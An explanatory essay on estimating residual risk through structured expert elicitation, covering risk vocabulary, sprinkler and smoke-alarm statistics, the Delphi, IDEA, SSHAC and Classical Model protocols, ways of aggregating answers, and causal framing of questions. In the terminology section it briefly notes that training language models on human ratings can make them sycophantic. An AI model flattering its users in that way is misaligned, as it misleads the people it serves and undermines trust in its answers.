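# Can expert elicitation estimate the risk that remains after mitigations?

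## What residual risk is and why experts are asked to estimate it

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. A nuclear plant with working emergency cooling still has some chance of melting its core, and a vaccinated population can still suffer an epidemic. Regulators and engineers often want a numerical estimate of this risk. Where accidents are too rare to count, they use expert elicitation, in which analysts question people who know the field and record their answers as probabilities or quantities. When the analysts follow a fixed, documented protocol, the practice is called structured expert judgement. Nuclear regulators, climate scientists and epidemiologists have used it, and AI risk researchers have recently started to use it too.

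### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft other standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people, property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability, or likelihood, of harm and its severity. The probability depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event happens, and whether they can avoid or limit the damage.

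A mitigation is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. A fence round a machine reduces exposure, better wiring makes ignition rarer, and a smoke alarm gives people time to get out. Auditors call such a measure a control, and engineers call it a barrier or a safeguard. The ISO/IEC guide uses the term "risk reduction measure" and defines residual risk as the risk that remains after such measures. According to the guide, every product has some residual risk, so the designer's task is to estimate the risk, compare it with the level society will tolerate, and reduce it until it falls below that level.

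The guide has no entry for inherent risk, the counterpart of residual risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) includes both terms in the glossary of its 2024 standards. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines inherent risk as the risk that exists "in the absence of any management actions", and residual risk as the portion that remains after management has acted. *Inherent Risk*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives a slightly narrower definition, worded as in a risk framework for companies. Under that definition, only the "direct or focused" actions that management takes to alter the risk's severity are absent.

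The word "portion" is a little misleading, because mitigations can add risk as well as remove it. ISO/IEC warns drafters that a measure against one risk may produce another, intolerable one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use) for advanced AI, gives an example. Developers train language models on human ratings partly so that the models refuse harmful requests, but the same training can make the models more sycophantic, and someone then has to decide whether to accept that. Residual risk properly includes such side effects, as well as dangers that nobody has thought of. An international definition from 2009, which BCMpedia's *Residual Risk* reproduces, includes a note that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk".

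Let M be a given set of mitigations. Inherent risk, R(0), is the risk that would exist without M if everything else stayed the same. Residual risk, R(M), is the risk that remains with M in place. The ratio R(M)/R(0) is the share of inherent risk that remains after mitigation. None of these three quantities has a definite value until the mitigations in M are specified.

### Homes with and without sprinklers

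House fires show how much the list matters. The figures below are for the United States in 2014–2018 and come from *Fire Safety in the United States since 1980*, a presentation by Messerschmidt, research director of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). The last column is derived from the one before it.

| Protection in the home | Deaths per 1,000 reported fires | Compared with no protection |
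|---|---|---|
| No smoke alarm, no sprinklers | 12.0 | – |
| Battery alarm, no sprinklers | 7.8 | 35% lower |
| Any alarm, no sprinklers | 5.9 | 51% lower |
| Hardwired alarm and sprinklers | 1.1 | 91% lower |

The residual risk of dying in a reported house fire could be 7.8, 5.9 or 1.1 per thousand, depending on the safeguards considered. The same number can also be a residual risk in one decision and an inherent risk in another. For a household that has just fitted an alarm, 5.9 is the residual risk. If that household then considers sprinklers, 5.9 is the inherent risk, because it is the risk without sprinklers.

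The measured effect of a safety measure also depends on the baseline. Ahrens (2019), in *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, used NFPA data for 2012–2016 and found a death rate 63% lower with hardwired alarms alone than with no protection, and 90% lower with hardwired alarms and sprinklers together. Adding sprinklers to hardwired alarms therefore cuts the rate from 37% of the unprotected level to 10%, a reduction of about 73%. NFPA Journal (2024), using data for 2017–2021, reports an 89% lower death rate with sprinklers because it compares all homes with and without sprinklers, regardless of alarms. The reduction also varies by type of harm. In the same comparison, injuries were only 31% lower and property losses 55% lower.

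A safeguard that is "in place" may not work. The 89% figure is for sprinklers that were present, whether or not they worked. They came on in 95% of the fires large enough to set them off, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners*, and NFPA Journal adds that they controlled 98% of the fires in which they came on. Together, these rates imply that about 7% of fires large enough to set off sprinklers were not controlled. Residual risk therefore includes both the failure of the safeguard and harm that a working safeguard cannot stop, such as the death of a person whose own clothing has caught fire. Smoke alarms also stop working over time. Firefighters in Dallas went back to homes where alarms with long-life batteries had been installed, and Ahrens reports that 84% were working in the second-year group and 22% in the tenth-year group.

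Even here the comparison is imperfect. Monitored alarms summon the fire brigade to trivial fires, so the records for protected buildings include many incidents in which nobody was likely to die, and the protection looks better than it is. But an alarm that prompts someone to take a smoking pan off the stove may prevent a fire that would have been recorded, and the comparison omits that benefit. Homes with sprinklers probably also differ from other homes in age and occupants. These data are still far better than most risk managers ever get.

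### Which of the two can be observed

Fire statisticians can compare deaths in homes with and without sprinklers because both kinds of home stand in the same streets. For other risks, usually only the situation with the mitigation or the one without it exists.

In a mature industry the controls are already running. Airlines, for example, don't stop maintaining their planes to measure what maintenance achieves. The accident record, however limited, therefore reflects residual risk, while inherent risk is a counterfactual that people can only imagine or model, which they find hard. The FAIR Institute's *Using the FAIR Model to Measure Inherent Risk*, an essay from an organisation that promotes a quantitative method for information risk, describes how its author asks people who have rated a business process for inherent risk to describe the "no controls" world they had in mind. Their description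 always still contains controls, such as hiring checks and governance rules. Without those as well, nearly everything becomes dangerous, and a staff cafeteria with no hygiene or vetting of the cook could be as alarming as an unguarded treasury.

The same difficulty affects residual risk when analysts derive it from inherent risk. A common method scores inherent risk at, say, 8, scores the controls at 4, and subtracts to get a residual risk of 4. This does arithmetic on scores that only express an order, and it starts from a level of risk that no one has observed. The FAIR Institute essay recommends that analysts instead measure the current risk first, name the controls that matter most, and rerun the analysis without them, singly or in groups. That seems right, and it amounts to writing down M.

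Jack Jones, who created the FAIR method, would define inherent risk as the current level of risk under existing controls and residual risk as whatever remains after additional controls, according to the FAIR Institute's *Inherent Risk vs. Residual Risk Explained in 90 Seconds*. An auditor would call the risk that a company runs today residual risk, while Jones would call it inherent risk. The two usages do not really conflict, since each refers to a different set of mitigations, but a reader cannot tell which one an elicited "residual risk" follows unless the mitigations are listed.

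With a new technology, or a measure that someone has only proposed, the mitigated risk is the counterfactual because the measure is not yet in place. For example, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 types of AI risk over the next five years, first under business as usual and then with "pragmatic mitigations". Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. With the mitigations, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. Business as usual includes some controls, so its risk is inherent only in the relative sense of risk without these particular mitigations. If nobody acts, events will test the business-as-usual estimates, but both sets of estimates were forecasts because the catastrophes had not happened when the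 experts answered.

### Why decision makers want the figure, and why counting seldom supplies it

Decisions often depend on residual risk because it is the risk that somebody has to live with. One such decision is whether to accept the risk. ISO/IEC (2022), the international guidance on information-security risk, has a clause on accepting residual risks and another on approval by "risk owners", the people answerable for them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the owner of a risk in a safety-critical industry must either accept what is left or spend more on reducing it. Another decision is which measure to fund. If a budget covers only one of two measures, it should go, other things equal, to the one that leaves less risk. A third is whether to let a plant operate, which a regulator decides by comparing the plant's estimated risk with a limit.

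AI developers have mostly avoided estimating residual risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best practice among the leading companies is to decide by capability thresholds, that is, by what a model can do in tests, without first estimating the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives a reason for this caution. It describes the lack of reliable estimates as the main limitation of explicit risk limits, and argues that the more a high-stakes decision depends on estimates, the more reliable they must be. It also points out that a limit gives companies a motive to produce low estimates.

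Severe accidents are usually too rare for analysts to estimate their rate by counting them. Suppose the limit is one severe accident per 10,000 years of plant operation. If accidents arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T plant-years is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, an analyst with no accidents on record needs that chance to be at most 0.05 when λ equals the limit, so T must be at least about 3/λ, or 30,000 plant-years. A hundred identical plants would take three centuries to build up that record. By then operators would have replaced most of the safeguards, so the early years would describe a different set of mitigations M. A serious accident would make the earlier record out of date much sooner, because the industry changes its controls in response.

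*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgement in safety analysis, cites an argument that the failure rates standards require of safety-critical systems are too low for anyone to demonstrate, even at the least critical level. Analysts therefore ask experts for estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends elicitation for AI risks that have no historical data, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses it, citing the nuclear industry as precedent. In that methodology, experts estimate how much a language model's help would change each parameter in a harm scenario.

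Experts are needed because data are lacking, but without data they also lack the feedback from which people learn to estimate well. No protocol removes this problem. Rae and Alexander write that in such cases expert judgement is "most necessary, but also most questionable".

### Three positions on the numbers

One response is that elicited numbers are usable if somebody validates them. The Classical Model, developed by Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, scores experts on seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon know, and gives more weight to those who do well. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, finds that the percentage errors of experts' forecasts are very fat-tailed, meaning that a few enormous misses can dominate the average. According to Rae and Alexander, the critics Bolger and Rowe argue that seed questions mainly reward skill at stating probabilities, which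 may not carry over to the question of real interest. Cooke answers that the weights are meant to pick out good calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and that he sees no reason why it should not carry over.

A more modest view is that the numbers are usable only for comparisons. If an expert overstates the risk with and without a safeguard by the same factor, the factor cancels in the ratio R(M)/R(0), and the ranking of two safeguards can be right even if every absolute figure is wrong. The factor does not cancel if the error differs between the two cases, as it would for an expert who trusts the safeguard too much. Rae and Alexander do not accept even rankings without justification. A ranked list of risks for cargo ships is among the claims they want researchers to stop basing on processed expert opinion.

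The harshest criticism of such numbers is that they are falsely precise. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, Kutej and Rass (2026) describe a condition they call ignorance, in which the relevant outcomes or mechanisms are unknown and neither a probability nor a plausible range is meaningful. A figure elicited under ignorance would look like a measurement without being one. Rae and Alexander come close to this view for very low failure rates, where they regard the expert's probability as, in practice, an endorsement of the design and the process behind it. But they find it plausible that experts deserve special standing where the causal mechanism is local and well understood. That would include many questions about valves but exclude many about societies.

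Which position is right may well vary by field, and it depends on three factual questions. The first, separation, is whether experts can judge a risk apart from its controls, imagining a safeguard removed or added while everything else stays the same. The second, specification, is whether experts have the same mitigations in mind and agree on whether one failure could disable several of them. If not, they are answering different questions. The third, calibration, is whether harms that experts give a 10% chance with the mitigations in place happen about one time in ten.

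## How expert judgements are collected, scored and combined

How far an estimate of residual risk can be trusted depends partly on how the analysts obtained it. They have to decide how much the experts may influence one another, whether to test them, and how to combine their answers. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost all the available methods have little empirical support.

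### Delphi: revision without a meeting

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed Delphi in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In an early experiment, seven specialists took the part of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs would cut American munitions output by a given amount. The specialists never met but answered five questionnaires, and between rounds the researchers passed on facts and considerations that other members had raised. The highest answer was about a hundred times the lowest at first and about twice the lowest by the end.

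A modern Delphi follows much the same steps. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. The facilitator circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their answers. The rounds continue until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is reached. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, class Delphi as a behavioural method, in which experts move towards a single answer by interacting, though the analyst can still average the answers if they continue to differ.

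Delphi uses anonymity because committees tend to follow their most senior or most talkative member, and because people who have defended a number aloud are slow to give it up. But it doesn't test the experts, so the facilitator learns how far apart they are and why, without learning whether any of them is well calibrated. In the RAND experiment, nobody could tell whether the last answers were more accurate than the first.

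### IDEA: a range first, then discussion

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) uses private answers and a second round, as Delphi does, but does not aim for agreement. Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate. The facilitator then shows the group all the estimates under code names, and the experts discuss why the estimates differ and whether everyone interpreted the question the same way. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst aggregates these mathematically.

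The question has four steps. The expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, and then says how confident he or she is, in per cent, that the truth lies between the two bounds. Asking for the bounds first is a guard against anchoring, the habit of starting from one number and adjusting too little. Letting experts choose their own confidence level also reduced overconfidence in earlier experiments. Since one expert may then be 60% confident and another 90%, the analyst rescales every range to a common level, usually 80%. With best estimate b, bounds l and u, and stated confidence m:

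lower bound = b − (b − l) × 80/m

upper bound = b + (u − b) × 80/m

An expert who gives a low estimate of 6, a high estimate of 20 and a best guess of 10, with 60% confidence in the range, therefore gets a rescaled range of about 4.7 to 23.3. The expert sees the new range and can change it in the second round.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried this on 14 questions about coming events on the Great Barrier Reef. Seventy-six people in eight groups took part by conference call and email. One question asked how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would count per two-minute tow at one reef. One participant first wrote 60, noticed the mistake during the discussion, and cut the figure to 0.6. The surveyors counted 0.14. A single round of estimates would have left the 60 in the average.

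Of the 44 people who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. The groups' 80% ranges contained about 69% of the true values in the first round and 77% in the second. The study had no control group, so part of the gain may have come from considering the questions a second time. The pooled estimates of all 58 people who finished did no better than those of the average group of five to nine.

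IDEA as usually run does not test its experts beforehand, but Hemming has since shown how to add performance weights from the Classical Model. The two methods are not fully compatible, because IDEA's four-step question does not specify whether the best estimate is a mean, a median or a mode, or how the probability outside the expert's range is split between the two tails. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which follows IDEA, treats the best estimate as a mode and fits a distribution to each expert's answers.

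### SSHAC: evaluators and integrators

The US nuclear industry's process grew out of a disagreement between two estimates of earthquake hazard. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated the seismic hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Their median estimates were fairly close, but their means were far apart, partly because one member of the Livermore panel expected much stronger ground motion than the rest. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) studied what had gone wrong and concluded in its 1997 report that much of the problem was procedural rather than seismological.

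The committee's remedy was to give people separate roles. A resource expert supplies data. A proponent expert argues for a particular model, usually their own. An evaluator weighs all the models impartially, including any they invented. An integrator builds the final distribution, which should represent the centre, the body and the range of the interpretations that informed specialists could defend, even if no participant personally agrees with the result.

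There are four levels of effort:

- At Level 1, an integrator or a small team works mainly from the literature.
- At Level 2, the team also contacts outside specialists about their data and models.
- At Level 3, the team holds workshops in which resource and proponent experts present their work and challenge one another, while peer reviewers follow the whole study.
- At Level 4, several evaluators each build their own distribution, and a facilitator-integrator runs their discussions and combines the results.

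SSHAC separates roles to stop advocates from presenting a favourite model as the state of knowledge, and to stop a single outlier from driving the result without anyone examining the reasons. It relies on argument and peer review to check quality and does not score its evaluators on questions with known answers, so a team can follow every step and still produce ranges that are too narrow.

### The Classical Model: testing the experts

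In Cooke's method, analysts typically interview the experts one at a time. For each question, experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, which are the values they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The analysts weight the experts by their scores on the seed questions, and can then score the weighted combination on the same questions as if it were another expert.

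The first score is statistical accuracy. The three percentiles cut the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). With N seed questions, let s₁ to s₄ be the shares of true answers that fall in each interval. The relative entropy of s with respect to p measures how far the two are apart, and is zero when they match:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

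If the expert's probabilities are right and the true answers fall independently, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score C is the probability that a variable with this distribution is at least as large as the observed value. A score near 1 means the answers fit the expert's probabilities well, and a score near 0 means an expert with correct probabilities would almost never do so badly.

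With 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should see 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four intervals. Suppose the counts are instead 6, 5, 4 and 5. The shares are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25, and the relative entropy is

0.30 ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.45) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.45) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.05) ≈ 0.631

Multiplying by 40 gives about 25.2, and C is about 0.000014. This expert is severely overconfident, since 11 of the 20 true answers lie outside the expert's ranges when only two should. The table compares this expert with three others.

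| True answers in the four intervals | Statistic | Score C |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 (ranges too wide) | 4.2 | 0.24 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 (ranges somewhat too narrow) | 6.1 | 0.10 |
| 6, 5, 4, 5 (ranges far too narrow) | 25.2 | 0.000014 |

The third expert's 90% ranges missed six answers out of 20, three times the expected two, yet the score is still above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistics. So the test detects little besides gross failures. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that 20 is the smallest number of seed questions on which an expert can score 1. With ten, a common number in practice, the best possible score is 0.83 and the chi-squared approximation is poor. They advise against reading much into the difference between, say, 0.4 and 0.8.

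An expert could do well on this score by giving very wide ranges, so the method also measures information. The analyst takes the range that covers all the experts' answers, and the true value if known, and extends it by a margin, usually 10% on each side. Let rₖ be the fraction of this range that lies in the expert's k-th interval. For one question,

information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

This is the relative entropy of the expert's distribution with respect to a flat one, averaged over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. The score depends on how the probability is distributed within the range, not only on the range's width. Hanea and Nane show that 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.15, because that expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

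The weight of expert e is then proportional to

C(e) × information(e) if C(e) ≥ α, and zero otherwise

where α is a cut-off. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while statistical accuracy varies over several orders of magnitude, so accuracy dominates the product. Suppose the expert with the score of 0.000014 is three times as informative as the one with 0.10. The overconfident expert still gets only about 0.04% of the weight in a panel of two.

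In theory, the cut-off ensures that, over a long run of questions, experts maximise their expected score only by stating what they really believe. Theory does not fix α, and analysts often choose the value that gives the combination its best score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Analysts can also use "item weights", which replace the average information score with the score on the particular question, so that an expert who gives a wide range on a question counts for less on it.

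Colson and Cooke describe a study in which nine experts estimated what fishing and other benefits of the North American Great Lakes would have been if ships had never brought in invasive species. The experts also answered thirteen seed questions about actual catches, spending and costs in 2006, figures that official reports published later. Their statistical accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. Weighting the experts equally gave a combined score of 0.044, while weighting them by performance, which relied on two experts, gave 0.928. The two combinations had similar medians, but the equally weighted ranges were on average 34% wider.

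This study is directly relevant to residual risk because its main questions compared the actual world with one in which a single thing was different. The seed questions could test only judgements about the actual world, since nobody will ever observe the lakes without the invaders. Seed questions for a safeguard have the same limit unless the analysts can find cases in which somebody added or removed a similar one. Hanea and Nane want seed questions to have exactly the same form as the questions of interest, because they see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Estimating residual risk often requires that second skill, because several safeguards may fail together.

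### Combining answers that differ by orders of magnitude

Experts' estimates of the probability of rare events can differ by factors of thousands, and the rule for combining them may then matter more than any one expert's estimate. Suppose five experts estimate the yearly probability of a severe accident with all safeguards in place as 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

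| Rule | Result | If the highest answer rises to 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Geometric mean | about 1 in 25,000 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Arithmetic mean | about 1 in 500 | about 1 in 50 |

If the regulator's limit is 1 in 10,000, the plant passes under the first two rules and fails badly under the third.

Each rule makes sense under a different view of why the experts disagree. The arithmetic mean suits a decision maker who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because the expected number of accidents is then dominated by the possibility that the pessimist is right. The geometric mean suits a case where all the experts are estimating the same quantity, with random errors that multiply it up or down. However, it is sensitive to very low answers, and a single zero makes the result zero. Extreme answers in either direction have little effect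 on the median, even when one comes from an expert who has noticed something the others missed. For a residual risk, I expect the arithmetic mean to be the safer default when the pessimist can give reasons, and a poor one when the 1 in 100 is a careless guess.

The averaging method also affects how effective a safeguard appears. Suppose one expert thinks a measure would cut a risk from 10% to 5%, and another thinks it would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.001%. With arithmetic means, the risk falls from 5.05% to about 2.5%, so about half of it remains. With geometric means, it falls from 1% to about 0.07%, so about 7% remains. The first expert expects 50% of the risk to remain and the second expects 1%, which average to about 26%. The arithmetic mean of the risks mostly reflects the expert who thinks the danger is large, even if the other expert knows more about the measure.

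Analysts who have full ranges rather than single numbers can average the experts' distributions, as the Classical Model does, or average the percentiles, as Hemming and colleagues did on the reef. Suppose two experts have 90% ranges of 1 to 2 and 9 to 10. Averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely to contain the true value. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities and gives a range from about 1 to 10. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compared the methods on the seed questions of 49 studies. Averaged percentiles failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 28 studies, compared with two for equally weighted distributions and three for performance-weighted ones. Averaging percentiles did little harm in the reef study, where the groups' 80% ranges contained 77% of the answers, but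 the risk of missing the true value grows as the experts' ranges move apart.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

When a panel's experts agree, this shows only that their errors are similar, not how large those errors are. Suppose each expert's error has standard deviation σ, and any two experts' errors have correlation 0.9, perhaps because they all learned from the same few incidents or rely on the same manufacturer's failure data. Their answers will then have a standard deviation of only about 0.32σ around the panel's average. But even with a very large panel, the error of that average will have a standard deviation of about 0.95σ, three times the spread of the answers. Adding more experts of the same kind would not help, and neither would another round of discussion unless somebody brought in new evidence.

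M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many elicitations on climate and energy, gives an example from physics in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. For more than two decades, the stated uncertainty around the officially recommended values for the speed of light did not include the value physicists accept today, even though the specialists involved had measurements to work from and reviewed one another's work.

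Delphi is the protocol most exposed to this problem, because convergence can be mistaken for success. Experts may move towards the middle because they have heard a good argument or because they dislike standing out, and the final numbers look the same in both cases. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, a recent application of IDEA, kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus, to avoid pressure to conform. Experts who answer privately can still repeat their first-round errors in the second round. Only a comparison with known answers can reveal these errors, which is the main argument for seed questions.

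### Morgan's warnings and the practitioners' replies

Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) critiques a method he uses himself. His first complaint is that people treat it as a cheap alternative to research, though he accepts elicitation when a decision cannot wait for the science. Hemming and colleagues largely agree, and add that waiting for data has its own risks and that the data may never come.

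A more serious problem is that experts in some subjects know a great deal but have no basis for making predictions. Morgan grows more doubtful as questions move away from natural science and well-tested models towards outcomes that depend on how individuals and societies behave. Colson and Cooke cite him and agree. Their ideal target for elicitation is a quantity such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which scientists could measure in principle but not in practice. Elicitation is therefore doubtful for many residual risks, because the chance that operators bypass a safeguard, or that attackers find a way round it, depends on behaviour.

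Morgan also insists that experts give numbers. When members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee put probabilities on the word "likely", their minimum values spanned four orders of magnitude. The practitioners don't dispute this or his evidence of overconfidence, which comes from 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, but they disagree with him about how to correct the overconfidence. Morgan relies on careful interviewing. In his example, a colleague says that the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. Asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a trip of 60 minutes and raises his maximum to 65. Morgan asks for the best estimate last, and often brings a junior researcher who knows the literature and can point out studies that the expert has overlooked. Cooke replies, in effect, that interviewers should do all this and then check whether it worked.

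The main dispute is whether to combine experts' judgements at all. Morgan generally prefers to show each expert's distribution separately, because averaging experts who hold different theories may produce a result that represents nobody's view. He is firmest about this when the average would go into a non-linear model, such as a model of layered safeguards. Suppose one expert thinks that each of two independent barriers fails half the time, and another thinks that each fails 1% of the time. The first expert's chance of a double failure is 25%, the second's is 0.01%, and the average of the two is about 12.5%. If the analyst averages the barriers first, each gets a failure probability of 25.5%, and the chance of a double failure is 6.5%. Averaging first roughly halves the estimated residual risk because it ignores that the expert who distrusts one barrier also distrusts the other.

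Colson and Cooke answer that a model or a decision often needs a single distribution, so somebody will combine the experts' judgements, if only informally. Cooke concedes that the laws of probability do not determine how to do this. He compares the problem to designing a bicycle, which has to obey Newton's laws but does not follow from them, and proposes to judge each method of combining judgements by how it performs. An analyst can accommodate both positions by running each expert's answers through the whole model, publishing the separate results, and combining only those results. Readers can then see whether a residual risk of 12.5% comes from experts who broadly agree or from one who said 25% and another who said almost zero.

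## What a question about mitigated risk must specify

Even a well-run panel can produce a useless estimate if its members answer different questions. "What will the risk be with the safeguard in place?" can mean the risk in situations where somebody has chosen to adopt the safeguard, or the risk if somebody imposed it. An expert who knew all the facts could still give very different answers to these two questions.

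### Adopted or imposed

Suppose a country faces either a high threat, with probability 0.2, or a low one, with probability 0.8. Without protection, the annual risk of a catastrophe is 2% under the high threat and 0.2% under the low one. A protective measure halves the risk in both cases. Governments adopt it mostly when they are worried, so it is in place in 80% of high-threat cases and 10% of low-threat cases.

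High-threat cases with the measure then make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the total, and low-threat cases with the measure make up 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Two thirds of the cases with the measure are therefore high-threat ones, and their average risk is

2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 0.1% = 0.70%

Only about 5% of the cases without the measure are high-threat ones, so their average risk is

0.053 × 2% + 0.947 × 0.2% ≈ 0.29%

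Imposing the measure everywhere would make the risk 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%, compared with 0.56% if nobody had it.

| Comparison | Risk with the measure | Risk without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments choose whether to adopt it | 0.70% | 0.29% | 2.4 |
| Everybody has it, or nobody does | 0.28% | 0.56% | 0.5 |

A measure that halves the risk appears to more than double it, because its presence is a sign of danger.

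Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter on causal inference, write P(Y | X) for the probability of Y when we find that X is the case, and P(Y | do(X)) for the probability when we step in and make X the case. Finding X narrows attention to certain cases and changes nothing in the world. Making X happen cuts the link between X and whatever normally brings it about. With Z as the threat level, the two quantities are

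P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

They differ only in the weights on the threat levels. The formula for P(Y | do(X)), which the chapter calls the adjustment formula, works here because the threat level is the only thing that affects both adoption and harm. In the chapter's example, a drug helps both men and women but looks harmful in the pooled figures, because most of the people who take it are women, who recover less often with or without it. Weighting the recovery rates for men and women by each sex's share of all patients gives an overall recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone took the drug and 78.2% if nobody did.

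Experts can make the same selection in their heads. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) consider asking forecasters how many people will die from Covid-19 if the US government mandates masks, and how many if it does not. A forecaster who is certain that a mandate would save lives may still predict more deaths with one, because they think a mandate is most likely if the epidemic gets very bad. Those answers are correct for the questions asked, but the difference between them does not measure the mandate's effect.

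The problem also came up in a dispute about decision markets, where people bet on an outcome under each of several possible decisions and get their money back for any decision that isn't taken. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that governments use these markets to choose policies. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the prices reflect P(Y | X), when the decision maker needs P(Y | do(X)). In one of Dynomight's examples, people bet on whether there will be a nuclear war if President Trump orders the US military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would account for the danger of combat between American and Russian forces, but also infer that a president who gives that order is likely to take other risks.

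Dynomight argues that putting the market in charge of the decision does not help. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and pays out on heads. Coin A is the better bet on present knowledge, but people should pay more for B because somebody may discover which kind it is. If they discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall, the organiser will flip A instead, and those who bet on B will get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and told traders that they would learn the truth about B a day before the close. They bid B far above A.

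In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices mislead, but he attributes the problem to information that arrives after people set the prices and before somebody makes the decision. He thinks this can be avoided by announcing the timing of a decision just before it happens and letting people with inside knowledge trade, or by making the decision at random.

Hanson's sequence is common in expert elicitation. Experts who estimate the risk in 2030 "if governments adopt the measure by 2029" are like the people betting on coin B, because whatever persuades governments in the meantime will be news about the threat. Karger and colleagues avoid this by telling forecasters to suppose that the policy takes effect immediately, with all else equal. Analysts could also tell experts to assume that governments adopt the measure for reasons unrelated to the threat. The conditional reading is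 still useful to an insurer whose clients have all chosen to adopt the measure, because those clients face the 0.70% risk.

### What else the question has to fix

In draft guidance on uncertainty, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) proposes a useful test for a question, which is whether someone with enough information could answer it precisely. "How much will fraud cost us with two-step login?" fails this test. The table shows what a bank would have to add.

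| What to fix | Example for a bank |
|---|---|
| Measures | Customers enter a code from an app; the existing fraud monitoring stays on |
| Coverage | All personal accounts, no business accounts |
| Compliance | Customers may switch it off, and the estimate should allow for those who do |
| Time | The system starts on 1 January; count losses over the next twelve months |
| Comparison case | Passwords and fraud monitoring only, over the same twelve months |
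| Response | Include thieves who start telephoning customers for their codes, and customers who choose weaker passwords |
| Harms | Money stolen from accounts, but not the time that locked-out customers lose |

Epidemiologists use a similar list. Didelez, in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology*, recommends describing a "target trial", the experiment that would answer the question if researchers could run it. They specify who is eligible, the treatments to compare, the method of assigning participants, the length of follow-up and the outcome to measure. This exposes questions that make no sense. For example, researchers couldn't randomly assign people to be "former smokers", because they can't give someone a history of smoking and quitting.

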